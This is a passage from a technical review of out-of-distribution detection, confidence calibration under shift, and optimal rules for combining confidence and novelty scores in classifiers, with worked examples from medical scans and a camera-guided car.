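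where *N* is the number of training examples and *p*(*x*) is their density around the input. If the density is 100 times lower, this part is ten times larger. MSP reflects only the overlap between classes, so it can remain high far from any training example.

Under semantic shift, no estimate of *p*(*y*|*x*) helps, however good it is. Softmax divides 100% among the known classes, so a confidence of 80% means "80%, provided that this scan shows one of the known conditions". ID calibration data can test only that conditional statement. If calibration on ID inputs is perfect and every prediction on an OOD input is wrong, then:

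**P(right | confidence *c*) = *c* × P(ID | confidence *c*)**

Suppose 500 ID scans receive a confidence of 95%, and 475 of those predictions are right. If 50 scans of an unknown disease receive the same confidence, accuracy at that level falls to 475 of 550, or 86%. If there are 500 of these scans instead, it falls to 47.5%. As with the filter's miss rate, the developer can't work out the size of this drop from ID data.

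Confidence can still be useful for ranking. If unknown diseases tend to get lower confidence than ordinary scans, the uncertainty layer will withhold a larger share of them. But selective classification methods aren't designed to ensure this. To reach 90% coverage, the developer sets a threshold at the 10th percentile of confidence on held-out ID data. This removes the most ambiguous ID inputs, but removes a novel input only if its confidence also falls below the threshold. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compares 18 of these methods on 44 image and tabular datasets. Some add an "abstain" class to the classifier, some train a separate output to select inputs, and others put a threshold on an existing score such as MSP. No method came out best on all the criteria, which included behaviour on OOD inputs.

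Scores that measure ambiguity can be nearly useless for detecting novel inputs. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) tested softmax entropy, which is highest when a classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes. For a standard network trained on ImageNet, softmax entropy separated ordinary test images from ImageNet-O, a set of images of other classes, with an AUROC of 0.51. This is a harsh test because the ImageNet-O images were selected for having made a similar network confident.

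### Why calibration drifts

Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration can get much worse on shifted inputs even when the labels still apply. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five intensities. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on mildly distorted images, but the ECE rose significantly as the distortion grew. Ensembles of ten networks stayed better calibrated, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network didn't have the same effect, so the ensemble's advantage didn't come simply from its size.

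Temperature scaling corrects the gap between confidence and accuracy on the held-out data. Under shift, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence, so the correction becomes too small. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) attributes this to networks using fine visual detail, which shifts tend to alter, as a shortcut to very confident predictions. Its training method filters out some of this detail and adjusts updates that would worsen in-distribution calibration. The method reduced calibration error by 40% on Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node slides.

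*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer image classifiers were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, the newer models' uncorrected ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while three older models' rose by between 0.016 and 0.051. The shift made the newer models more confident relative to their accuracy, which partly offset their underconfidence.

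Calibrating such a model on ID data removes this margin. For example, a model might be right 86% of the time on ID data with an average confidence of 77%, which temperature scaling would raise to 86%. If its accuracy fell to 65% on damaged images, its confidence might fall to 66% without the correction but only to 76% with it, leaving the model overconfident by 11 points instead of 1. Hekler and colleagues saw temperature scaling worsen calibration in another new model, EVA, raising its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest intensities of distortion.

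These findings did not carry over well to medicine. On four biomedical data sets, which included X-ray, ultrasound and skin images, the type of network mattered more than its generation, and convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that is well calibrated on everyday photographs will be well calibrated on medical images.

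In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical, and studied their calibration under realistic shifts such as new scanners, different patient populations and different tissue stains. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both ID and shifted inputs.

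For single models, adding photographs of textures unrelated to the tasks to the calibration data improved calibration under shift. One photograph for about every ten examples in the ID calibration set was generally enough. The photographs probably help by making the fitted correction more cautious. On several data sets, adding them made ID calibration worse, so a developer who uses them may get less accurate confidence scores on ordinary inputs.

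Ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than single models, whichever correction Roschewitz and colleagues applied. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave lower calibration error under shift, while applying it to the average often gave lower calibration error on ID inputs. Texture photographs often made the ensembles' calibration worse. Ensembling pretrained models and calibrating each one first is therefore a reasonable default for images, though no single recipe is always best.

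### Adjusting confidence to the input

Calibrating with a single temperature makes the same adjustment for familiar and strange images. Density-aware calibration instead raises the temperature for inputs whose features lie far from their nearest neighbours in the training data. Roschewitz and colleagues found that it helped considerably on mammograms, made some corrections worse on tissue slides, and had little effect on several other data sets.

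Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, applied a similar idea to a small camera-guided car on an indoor track. From each image, a network predicted whether the car would still be safely on course up to 50 time steps later. They corrected the prediction with a temperature that depends on two anomaly scores between 0 and 1:

***T* = *T*ₖ × exp(*w*ᵨ ρ + *w*_δ δ)**

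Here *T*ₖ is an ordinary temperature for predictions *k* steps ahead. The visual score ρ measures how badly a generative model reconstructs recent camera images, and δ measures unusual steering and motion. The weights *w* control how strongly each score lowers confidence. With *T*ₖ = 1, a visual weight of 1 and no motion anomaly, a prediction of 95% safe stays at 95% when ρ is 0 but falls to 75% when ρ is 1. An uncertainty layer with a threshold of 80% would then withhold the prediction.

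Mao and colleagues fitted the weights on artificial faults such as fog and image compression, then tested the car under four real ones: darkness, blur, noisy controls and processing delays. They also averaged each prediction over the original image and eight slightly altered copies. The average ECE under the four faults was 0.274 without correction, 0.233 with isotonic regression, 0.218 with temperature scaling, 0.184 with density-aware calibration and 0.116 with their method. Nearly all the gain came from the image averaging and the visual score. The motion score made no significant difference, probably because a car with faulty controls soon drives into positions where its camera images look unusual too.

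This is good evidence that an OOD score can improve confidence estimates on shifted inputs. The faults hardly affected the original confidence, which distinguished shifted from ordinary images with an AUROC of only 0.54, compared with 0.83 for the visual score. However, an ECE of 0.116 still means that confidence and accuracy differed by about 12 percentage points on average, and in darkness the gap was 16.5 points. The visual score also reaches its maximum at two standard deviations above the ordinary average, so the method can't lower confidence further for more extreme images.

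Calibration also doesn't restore information lost in the shift. The uncorrected network gave a safe moment a higher score than an unsafe one 94% of the time in normal conditions, but only 68% in darkness. Every input in the four tests had a correct label, because an overhead camera recorded whether the car stayed on course, so the experiment doesn't show what the method would do with an input that has none. The control faults also go beyond covariate shift, since a car with bad steering may leave the track from a position that a car with working steering could handle.

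Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) tested near-OOD inputs in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*. They used a Bayesian neural network to classify chest X-rays as pneumonia, COVID-19 or no findings. Such a network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value, and theirs averages 80 predictions, each made with randomly drawn weights. The near-OOD test set had 8,500 X-rays covering five findings that the classifier had no label for, such as a collapsed lung or scarring.

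Xu and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged probabilities, because confidence alone doesn't show how the remaining probability is spread. With three classes and a confidence of 90%, the entropy is 0.325 if the other 10% all goes to one class and 0.394 if the two remaining classes share it equally. They trained the network to make high-confidence, low-entropy predictions when it is right and low-confidence, high-entropy predictions when it is wrong. They then sharpened the more certain predictions with one temperature and softened the less certain ones with another.

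Applying the two temperatures raised the entropy's AUROC on the near-OOD X-rays from 0.711 to 0.745. The Mahalanobis score reached 0.612, and the best of the six feature-based scores reached 0.650. In the medical benchmarks of Gutbrod and colleagues, by contrast, feature-based scores tended to do better than MSP. An AUROC of 0.745 still means that in about a quarter of random pairs, the ordinary X-ray has higher entropy than the one with the unknown finding.

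The step that improved detection made calibration slightly worse, raising ECE on ID images from 0.0056 to 0.0100. Ordinary temperature scaling would have lowered it to 0.0039. All three values are small, but the results show that ranking novel inputs well and stating accurate probabilities are separate goals.

The result also depends on where Xu and colleagues got their images. The near-OOD images came from the same archive as the "no findings" class, while the other two classes came from different archives. A network that had partly learned to recognize the archive would tend to classify images with unknown findings as healthy, which would make them harder to detect. The AUROC might therefore differ in a hospital where all the images come from the same machines.

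### Measuring density and ambiguity separately

An ambiguous input and a novel one can produce identical averaged probabilities. In an ensemble of two networks, for example, both might assign 50% to each of two conditions when given an ambiguous scan. Given a scan of an unknown disease, one network might assign 100% to the first condition and the other 100% to the second. The average is 50% each in both cases, with an entropy of 0.69. The two cases differ only in how much the networks disagree. Subtracting the networks' average entropy from the entropy of the averaged probabilities measures this disagreement, giving 0 for the ambiguous scan and 0.69 for the unknown disease.

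A developer who had trained only one of these networks would see complete certainty about the unknown disease. Mukhoti and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an ensemble's averaged prediction has the same entropy for two inputs, but its members disagree more about one of them, then at least one member has lower softmax entropy for that input. An earlier version of their paper, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), illustrates the problem with 30 copies of a network trained on CIFAR-10. When the copies classified house numbers, softmax entropy varied considerably between copies.

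Mukhoti and colleagues propose Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which takes two measurements from one network. After training, DDU fits a bell-shaped distribution to the feature vectors of each class. Unlike the earlier Mahalanobis score, it gives each class its own covariance matrix. The density of a new feature vector under these distributions shows how familiar the input is, and the softmax entropy shows how ambiguous it is between the known classes. If the density is low, the user should disregard the entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that ambiguity has no meaning for such an input, because *p*(*y*|*x*) is *p*(*x*, *y*)/*p*(*x*), which is undefined where *p*(*x*) is zero.

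The density is informative only if the network keeps unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones. An ordinary network may map both to the same features, a problem called feature collapse. DDU counters it with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, and spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. Together they help keep distances between features roughly proportional to distances between images.

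Temperature scaling changes the softmax but not the density, so DDU can improve calibration without affecting novelty detection. The table compares DDU's AUROC with that of softmax entropy from a single network and entropy from an ensemble, which had five members for the CIFAR tests and three for ImageNet.

| Training data and network | OOD data | Single network | DDU | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
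| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | Tiny ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-O | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | ImageNet-O | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

DDU did much better than the ensemble when both used ResNet-50, but worse when both used VGG-16, which has no residual connections. It also runs faster. In a task that labels every pixel of a photograph, it took 264 milliseconds per image, compared with 876 for a three-member ensemble.

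DDU may need more data than some medical projects have. Kotelevskii and colleagues tested it on an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents. With 2,000 training points, it gave results similar to their own method's, but with 200, its scores became rough and did not mark the unreliable region between the classes.

### Is an ensemble enough?

*Position* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) argues that uncertainty about labels can never be enough, even with an ensemble, and that a safe system also needs an estimate of *p*(*x*). Part of the argument is that disagreement among *M* equally weighted networks can't exceed log *M*, which is 0.69 for two networks and 1.61 for five, so two inputs that differ greatly in strangeness can receive the same score. This limit probably matters little for a system that only has to accept or reject, because an input near the maximum would be rejected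 anyway. The more serious problem is that all the networks may confidently agree on the same wrong label, leaving no disagreement to measure.

They also ran an experiment with five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and a test set in which 20% of the images were house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high entropy, but so did many ordinary images. Disagreement was not systematically higher for the house numbers, and withholding predictions by disagreement worked worse than withholding them by MSP. Multiplying the predicted probabilities by the true input density worked much better. That density is unavailable in practice, so this result is an upper limit on what a real density model could achieve.

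The experiment is weaker evidence against ensembles than it seems. Mukhoti and colleagues also used five networks and the same two data sets, and disagreement alone detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.97, so its performance must depend on details such as the network and its training. Aldomà and colleagues also concede that *p*(*x*) is very hard to model for complex data such as images, and the poor record of likelihood-based filters supports this.

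Ensembles have the better record on shifted inputs that still have a correct label. Both Ovadia and colleagues and Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles improved calibration on such inputs, so an ensemble is a good choice for the uncertainty layer if the system can run several networks. An ensemble may still flag an unknown disease, but its confidence can't be read as the probability that its prediction is right. The system needs separate evidence that the input belongs to one of the known classes. A density computed from features, as in DDU, is a more practical source of that evidence than a full model of *p*(*x*).

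## Why are two scores needed, and what is the best rule for combining them?

A system needs separate scores for unfamiliar inputs and likely errors because a classifier can label an unfamiliar input correctly and mislabel a familiar one. An input that is somewhat unfamiliar and somewhat ambiguous can be too risky to accept, even if neither problem alone would justify rejecting it. Applying a separate threshold to each score lets such inputs through. A rule that adds the two risks would reject them, but it needs estimates that are often hard to get.

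### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a safety monitor should look for wrong predictions instead of unfamiliar inputs. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, and call all other inputs "out of model scope". The scope is specific to each trained network, so retraining will probably change it even if the training distribution stays the same.

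Brightened CIFAR-10 photographs illustrate the difference. One network labelled 93.7% of the original test images correctly, 80.4% after mild brightening, and 37.9% at the strongest setting. A perfect OOD filter would reject about four correct predictions for every wrong one if the mildly brightened images counted as OOD, and would accept all the wrong predictions if they counted as ID.

Guérin and colleagues then measured how many errors a perfect OOD filter would catch. They paired each of three ID image sets with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network fail. They knew which images were OOD, so they could simulate a filter that rejects every OOD image and no ID images. On the new classes, the filter caught a median of less than 93% of wrong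 predictions. The rest were ordinary mistakes on ID images. On the altered images, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many correct predictions.

That share depends on the mix of inputs. The invented table in the first section had 100 OOD inputs and 70 ordinary mistakes, so a perfect filter would catch 100 of 170 wrong predictions, or 59%. The share would be lower if OOD inputs were rarer.

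The same reasoning affects how developers should build the filter. They usually fit it to all the training data, including images that the classifier gets wrong. One of the networks in these experiments misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of these were outliers that stretched the region the filter treated as normal. Guérin and colleagues left misclassified images out when fitting a simple filter that draws boxes around the training features. On average, the filter then caught 77% of errors, up from 75%, and about 68% of its rejections were justified, as before.

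Later work on monitoring takes up the distinction. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of threshold selection, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, partly to avoid deciding what is OOD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based aircraft landing, calls the approach a refinement of OOD monitoring and defines a model's scope as the inputs on which it is "acceptably accurate". It also notes that many existing OOD detectors can serve as error detectors. Developers can therefore keep their detectors but should test them against the deployed model's errors.

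### Do the usual scores measure the right thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual scores don't measure unfamiliarity properly either. A feature-based score measures whether the classifier's features for an input are far from those of the training data. MSP measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label applies. An input can come from a different distribution without either being true.

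For example, one network was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, then given pictures of dogs. Its training never required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.54.

Li, Lu and colleagues estimated how far this problem limits larger networks by training a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features. They used labelled examples of both, which a real filter wouldn't have. The classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult set of images from outside ImageNet's classes, even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data. A non-linear classifier might do somewhat better, but no score computed from the features can detect a difference they don't contain.

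Even when the features contain the difference between in-distribution and OOD inputs, a filter may not pick out the directions in feature space that show it. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required OOD examples, and the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others.

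MSP can be low for ID inputs and high for OOD inputs. ImageNet photographs that show several objects are ID, but the classifier has low confidence in any single label for them. Scores based on the classifier's outputs separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The same scores did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures, because the classifier was as confident about those as about ordinary images.

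One of their examples also supports Guérin and colleagues' argument. A language model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and was right 96% of the time. On sentence pairs from another collection, SNLI, uncertainty scores failed to flag more than 95% of them. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is covariate shift, and many of the accepted predictions may have been right, which means the miss rate alone can't show whether the model was unsafe.

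Some filters detect certain far-OOD sets almost perfectly, so Li, Lu and colleagues go too far when they conclude that using classifiers trained only on ID data to detect OOD inputs is "fundamentally flawed". Their criticism is fair for near-OOD inputs, and it applies to combined scores too. Combining two scores helps only if they fail on different inputs. When Li, Lu and colleagues added a normalized Mahalanobis score to MSP, the sum improved detection of textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on other OOD sets.

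Better OOD detection can also make error detection worse. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, compared MSP with the energy score on a classifier for 200 ImageNet classes, using photographs of plants as OOD inputs. Energy separated ID from OOD images better, but it did so by scoring the classifier's mistakes on ID images more like its correct predictions. It separated OOD images from correctly classified ones no better than MSP did. A system that replaced MSP with energy would therefore have accepted more wrong predictions overall.

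### The optimal rule

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out what a system should do if it knew both distributions exactly. Their rule uses these quantities, with costs in units where an ordinary mistake on an ID input costs 1:

- *r*(*x*) is the probability that the prediction is wrong if the input is ID. With perfect class probabilities, it equals 1 minus MSP.
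- *g*(*x*) = *p*_OOD(*x*) / *p*_ID(*x*) is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the input is under the OOD distribution than under the ID distribution.
- π is the share of all inputs that are OOD.
- *e*₁ is the cost of rejecting an ID input, *e*₂ the cost of giving a prediction on an OOD input, and *e*₃ the cost of rejecting an OOD input. Predicting on an OOD input must cost more than rejecting it.

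The system can decide about each input separately, by comparing the cost of predicting with the cost of rejecting. Weighting each cost by how often such an input arrives from each distribution gives:

**Predict: (1 − π) *p*_ID(*x*) *r*(*x*) + π *p*_OOD(*x*) *e*₂**

**Reject: (1 − π) *p*_ID(*x*) *e*₁ + π *p*_OOD(*x*) *e*₃**

The system should reject when predicting costs more. Moving the OOD terms to one side and dividing by (1 − π) *p*_ID(*x*) gives the optimal rule:

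**reject *x* if *r*(*x*) + (*e*₂ − *e*₃) × π/(1 − π) × *g*(*x*) > *e*₁**

If an input could never come from the ID distribution, *g*(*x*) is infinite and the system rejects it. Otherwise, the rule adds the risk of an ordinary mistake to the risk that the input is OOD, and compares the total with the penalty for an unnecessary rejection. The reject option doesn't change the best label for an accepted input, so a developer can train the classifier first and add the rule afterwards.

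Suppose that rejecting an ordinary scan costs 0.2, giving a prediction on an OOD scan costs 10, and rejecting an OOD scan costs nothing. One scan in 100 is OOD. A particular scan has a 15% chance of a wrong prediction if it is ID, and it is equally probable under both distributions, so *r* = 0.15 and *g* = 1. The rule gives:

**0.15 + 10 × (0.01/0.99) × 1 ≈ 0.25**

This exceeds 0.2, so the system should reject the scan. Because *g* is 1, the chance that this scan is OOD equals the overall share of 1%, which makes the result easy to check:

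| Decision | Cost if ID (99% likely) | Cost if OOD (1% likely) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | 0.15 | 10 | 0.249 |
| Reject | 0.20 | 0 | 0.198 |

A system that compared each risk with a threshold of 0.2 would accept this scan, because the risk of an ordinary mistake is 0.15 and the OOD risk is about 0.10.

Tightening the thresholds wouldn't solve the problem. To reject this scan, the developer would have to reject every scan with either *r* of at least 0.15 or *g* of at least 1, depending on which threshold was tightened. The stricter limit on *r* would reject a scan with *r* = 0.15 and *g* = 0.1, although its total is only 0.16. The stricter limit on *g* would reject one with *r* = 0.05 and *g* = 1, although its total is only 0.15. Two thresholds accept a rectangle on a graph of *r* against *g*, whereas the optimal rule accepts a triangle.

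Two thresholds come close to the optimal rule when ID and OOD inputs are easy to separate. For a photograph of a cat with *g* = 10,000, the OOD term is about 1,000, so any sensible filter would reject it. For a very typical scan with *g* = 0.001, that term is close to zero and only *r* matters. Two thresholds do worse mainly on near-OOD inputs with intermediate values of *g*.

### Why one score is not enough

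The rule needs a ratio of densities, so knowing how rare an input is among ID data isn't enough. Li, Lu and colleagues give an example in which ID values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −3 and 3 are equally rare among ID data, but the ratio *g* is about 0.0003 at −3 and about 55 at 3. A filter that measures only distance from the ID data would treat the two values alike, although 3 is much more likely to be OOD.

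Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the class probabilities aren't enough either when some classes are missing from the training data. Suppose the true probabilities for a scan are 90% for one known disease, 5% for another and 5% for an unknown disease. For a second scan they are 9%, 0.5% and 90.5%. An ideal classifier trained only on the known diseases would give both scans an MSP of 94.7%, because it divides all the probability between the two labels it has. No threshold on MSP could accept the first scan and reject the second.

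An artificial example from Franc and colleagues shows the limits of using either score alone. Three ID classes form overlapping bell curves, and the OOD inputs form a narrow peak at the centre of one of them. At that point, the best possible classifier has only about a 9% chance of error on an ID input, so its confidence does little to reveal the OOD inputs. The system had to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and no more than 20% of OOD inputs, which no threshold on *r* alone could achieve. A threshold on *g* alone met both requirements with an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted ID inputs, and combining the two scores with the best weight lowered that rate to 13.3%. The AUROC was 0.88 both for *g* alone and for the combination, so it did not reflect the improvement.

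In that example, the developer limits the two acceptance rates instead of assigning a penalty to each outcome. Franc and colleagues prove that the best rule still compares *r*(*x*) + *w* *g*(*x*) with a threshold, for some weight *w*. One step of the proof considers a rule that accepts one input and rejects another with a lower *r* and no higher *g*. Accepting more inputs like the second and fewer like the first would reduce errors without accepting fewer ID inputs or more OOD inputs, so the original rule wasn't the best. This version doesn't require π, so it can be used when nobody knows how many OOD inputs will arrive, but choosing *w* still requires information about the OOD distribution.

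ID data can't provide that information. If the OOD values in the bell-curve example centred on −2, the ID data would look the same, but the suspicious value would be −3 instead of 3. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proves more generally that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method that uses only ID data is guaranteed to get close to the best rule, however much data it has. Every practical rule therefore depends on either an assumption about what OOD inputs look like or examples of them.

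### Four practical rules

In practice, a developer has only the confidence score *c*(*x*) and the OOD score *u*(*x*). Each rule below combines them into one score and applies a threshold *t* to it.

| Rule | Reject when | What the developer needs besides thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds | *u* ≥ λ or *c* < τ | Nothing |
| Weighted sum | (1 − *c*) + *w* *u* > *t* | A weight |
| SIRC | (1 − *c*) × (1 + exp(*b*(*u* − *a*))) > *t* | The mean and spread of *u* on ID data |
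| Plug-in estimator | (1 − *c*) + weight from costs × estimate of *g* > *t* | Costs and an estimate of *g* |

The **two-threshold rule** uses only how each score ranks the inputs, so it doesn't matter whether *u* is a distance, an energy or a p-value. Li, Sha and colleagues prove that the best pair of thresholds is never worse than the best single threshold on either score. This holds because the developer can always set one threshold so loosely that it rejects nothing. The guarantee applies to the data used to choose the thresholds, and a badly chosen second threshold can still make results worse on new data.

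**Weighted sum.** This rule has the same form as the optimal one, but it is optimal only if *u* is proportional to *g*, and most OOD scores are not. If *u* were the logarithm of *g*, it would rank inputs perfectly, and a threshold on *u* alone would work as well as one on *g*. But raising *g* from 1 to 10 would add as much to *u* as raising it from 10 to 100, whereas in the scan example the first step raises the true OOD risk by about 0.9 and the second by about 9. No single weight on *u* would be right for both steps.

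A weighted sum can also make the system worse at detecting wrong predictions on ID inputs. Many OOD scores vary among ID inputs for reasons unrelated to whether the prediction is right, so adding such a score to 1 − *c* adds noise to the comparison between correct and incorrect predictions.

**SIRC.** Xia and Bouganis designed Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC) to avoid this problem. Written so that higher values mean more risk, its score is:

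***s*(*x*) = (1 − *c*(*x*)) × (1 + exp(*b*(*u*(*x*) − *a*)))**

They set *a* to three standard deviations above the average OOD score of ID data, and *b* to 1 divided by that standard deviation. For a typical ID input, the second factor is 1.05, so the combined score depends almost entirely on confidence. The factor rises to 2 at three standard deviations above the average and to 21 at six.

With a threshold *t* of 0.2, the system accepts a prediction that has a confidence of 85% and a typical OOD score, because *s* is 0.16. If the OOD score is instead three standard deviations above the average, *s* is 0.30 and the system rejects the prediction. The developer needs no OOD examples to set *a* and *b*.

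SIRC's weakness is that it multiplies the two risks. If the classifier is 99.9% confident about an input whose OOD score is six standard deviations above the average, *s* is only 0.001 × 21 = 0.02, and the system accepts the prediction. This could happen with an unknown disease that looks very much like a known one. The optimal rule adds the risks, so high confidence can't cancel a large OOD risk.

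Narasimhan and colleagues and Franc and colleagues both point out that SIRC differs from the optimal rule, so it can do worse when the two scores are ideal. However, Franc and colleagues found that SIRC sometimes beat the weighted sum with the OOD scores that developers usually have.

**Plug-in estimators.** Narasimhan and colleagues take the optimal rule and replace its unknown quantities with estimates. They use the costs *c*_in for rejecting an ID input and *c*_out for accepting an OOD one, and give an ordinary mistake the remaining weight, 1 − *c*_in − *c*_out. The system rejects an input if:

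**(1 − *c*_in − *c*_out) × (1 − *c*(*x*)) + *c*_out × *g*(*x*) > *c*_in**

The costs therefore determine the weights, so there is no need to search for the best ones. For example, if rejecting an ID input costs 0.1 and accepting an OOD input costs 0.05, a prediction with 90% confidence and *g* = 1 scores 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.135, so the system rejects it. If *g* were 0.1, the score would be 0.09 and the system would accept it.

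One version of the estimator needs only ID data and treats an existing OOD score as an estimate of the likelihood ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the resulting rule's loss is close to the optimal rule's if the estimates of the class probabilities and the ratio are accurate. But an ordinary OOD score may be a poor estimate of the ratio. On ImageNet, the estimator did better than plain MSP on five of eight OOD sets with one such score, and worse on all eight with another.

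### Learning the likelihood ratio from recordings

A second version of the plug-in estimator learns *g* from unlabelled inputs that the system has recorded in use. Some of these are ID and some are OOD, and nobody has to sort them. The developer trains a second classifier to tell the recordings from a set of known ID inputs. If the two sets are the same size, this classifier's ideal odds that an input came from the recordings are:

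**odds(*x*) = (1 − π) + π *g*(*x*)**

Here π is the fraction of the recordings that are OOD. Rearranging gives *g*(*x*) = (odds(*x*) − (1 − π)) / π. If 10% of the recordings are OOD and the odds for an input are 1.9, then *g* = (1.9 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 10.

When OOD inputs are rare, a small error in the odds could cause many false alarms. Suppose only 1% of the recordings are OOD and the true *g* is 1, so the correct odds are 1. If the classifier estimates the odds at 1.05 instead, the estimate of *g* becomes 6. In the scan example, that would raise the OOD risk from 0.10 to 0.61, enough to reject a scan that had no chance of an ordinary mistake.

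The developer must also estimate π. Narasimhan and colleagues do this with a small set of inputs that they assume are all ID. Franc and colleagues estimate it while training the second classifier, using a modified formula for the classifier's output. Their method assumes that the OOD distribution is not itself a mixture that includes the ID distribution. If it were, it would be impossible to tell from the data which inputs belong to which group.

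With a ratio learned in this way, the weighted sum did better than SIRC and every existing score that Franc and colleagues compared. However, their test images came from the same OOD data sets as the unlabelled training images. Narasimhan and colleagues also tested the harder case, in which different kinds of OOD inputs appear after training. There, the version that used only ID data often did better than the one that learned from recordings. A learned ratio is therefore most useful when the same anomalies keep coming back, such as scans from a machine with a recurring fault. It offers much less assurance against a disease that has never appeared in the recordings.

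### Uncertainty wrappers

A related design from safety engineering, the uncertainty wrapper, surrounds a finished model without changing it and estimates how likely each output is to be wrong. Michael Kläs and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering proposed it. One part of the wrapper estimates the probability *s* that the system is operating outside its intended scope, as when a car is driven in a country its developers didn't plan for. "Scope" here means the intended conditions of use, as in an operational design domain, not the set of inputs the model gets right.

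Another part estimates the probability of error *q* within that scope, using factors that affect input quality, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. A decision tree sorts labelled test cases into groups with similar conditions. The wrapper then uses a cautious upper limit on each group's error rate as its estimate of *q*. For example, if the model made 30 mistakes on 1,000 rainy images, the observed error rate would be 3%, but the 95% upper limit would be about 4%.

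If every output outside the scope counts as wrong, the overall probability of error is:

**1 − (1 − *s*) × (1 − *q*)**

With *s* at 1% and *q* at 4%, this is about 5%. The formula lets two moderate risks add up to an unacceptable one, which two separate thresholds do not.

Rejecting when the wrapper's probability exceeds *e*₁ is the optimal rule if "out of scope" means OOD, predicting on an OOD input incurs the same loss as an ordinary mistake, and every rejection incurs a loss of *e*₁.

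Those costs aren't always realistic. In the scan example, *s* is 1% and *q* is 15%, so the wrapper gives a 15.9% chance of error, and a threshold of 20% would accept the scan. The optimal rule rejects it because a prediction on an OOD scan costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake. A developer who uses a wrapper in such a system should keep *s* and *q* available separately, so that OOD predictions and ordinary mistakes can be assigned different costs.

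The wrapper's main advantage is that engineers can understand its inputs. They can check whether it was raining or the lens was dirty, but they can't easily check a distance between feature vectors. However, the wrapper can account only for conditions its developers thought to measure. For example, an unknown disease in a sharp, well-lit scan would change none of the quality factors.

### When a hard filter is still reasonable

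A hard filter can be set so that it never rejects an input the optimal rule would accept. In the scan example, the OOD term reaches 0.2 when *g* is 1.98, and above that value the optimal rule rejects the scan even if the classifier is certain of its label. A filter with its threshold at 1.98 therefore rejects only scans that the optimal rule also rejects. The same is true of an uncertainty layer that withholds predictions when *r* exceeds 0.2. With these thresholds, the pair's only mistakes are accepting inputs whose combined risk is too high.

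A hard filter is also sensible when the developer can't estimate *g* well. Without OOD examples, the developer can't learn from the data how much weight to give an OOD score, but can still use ID data to set a threshold with a known false-alarm rate on ordinary inputs.

An unknown OOD share creates a similar problem. For the scan with *r* = 0.15 and *g* = 1, the optimal decision changes when π is about 0.5%. At 0.4%, the total is 0.19 and the system should accept the scan, but at 1% it should reject it. As Xia and Bouganis point out, practitioners can choose how serious each type of error is relative to the others, but they can't control the share of OOD inputs and probably know little about it. A hospital that receives ten times as many unusual scans during an outbreak would need a different weight, and might not notice in time to change it.

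Separate thresholds are also easier to audit. An inspector can test a statement such as "the system rejects every image with an average brightness below this value" without examining the classifier. A weighted sum lets high confidence offset strangeness, so retraining the classifier can change which strange inputs the system accepts. Separate thresholds also show why the system rejected an input. That matters if the fallbacks differ, for example if a technician should repeat a corrupted scan but a second radiologist should read an ambiguous one.

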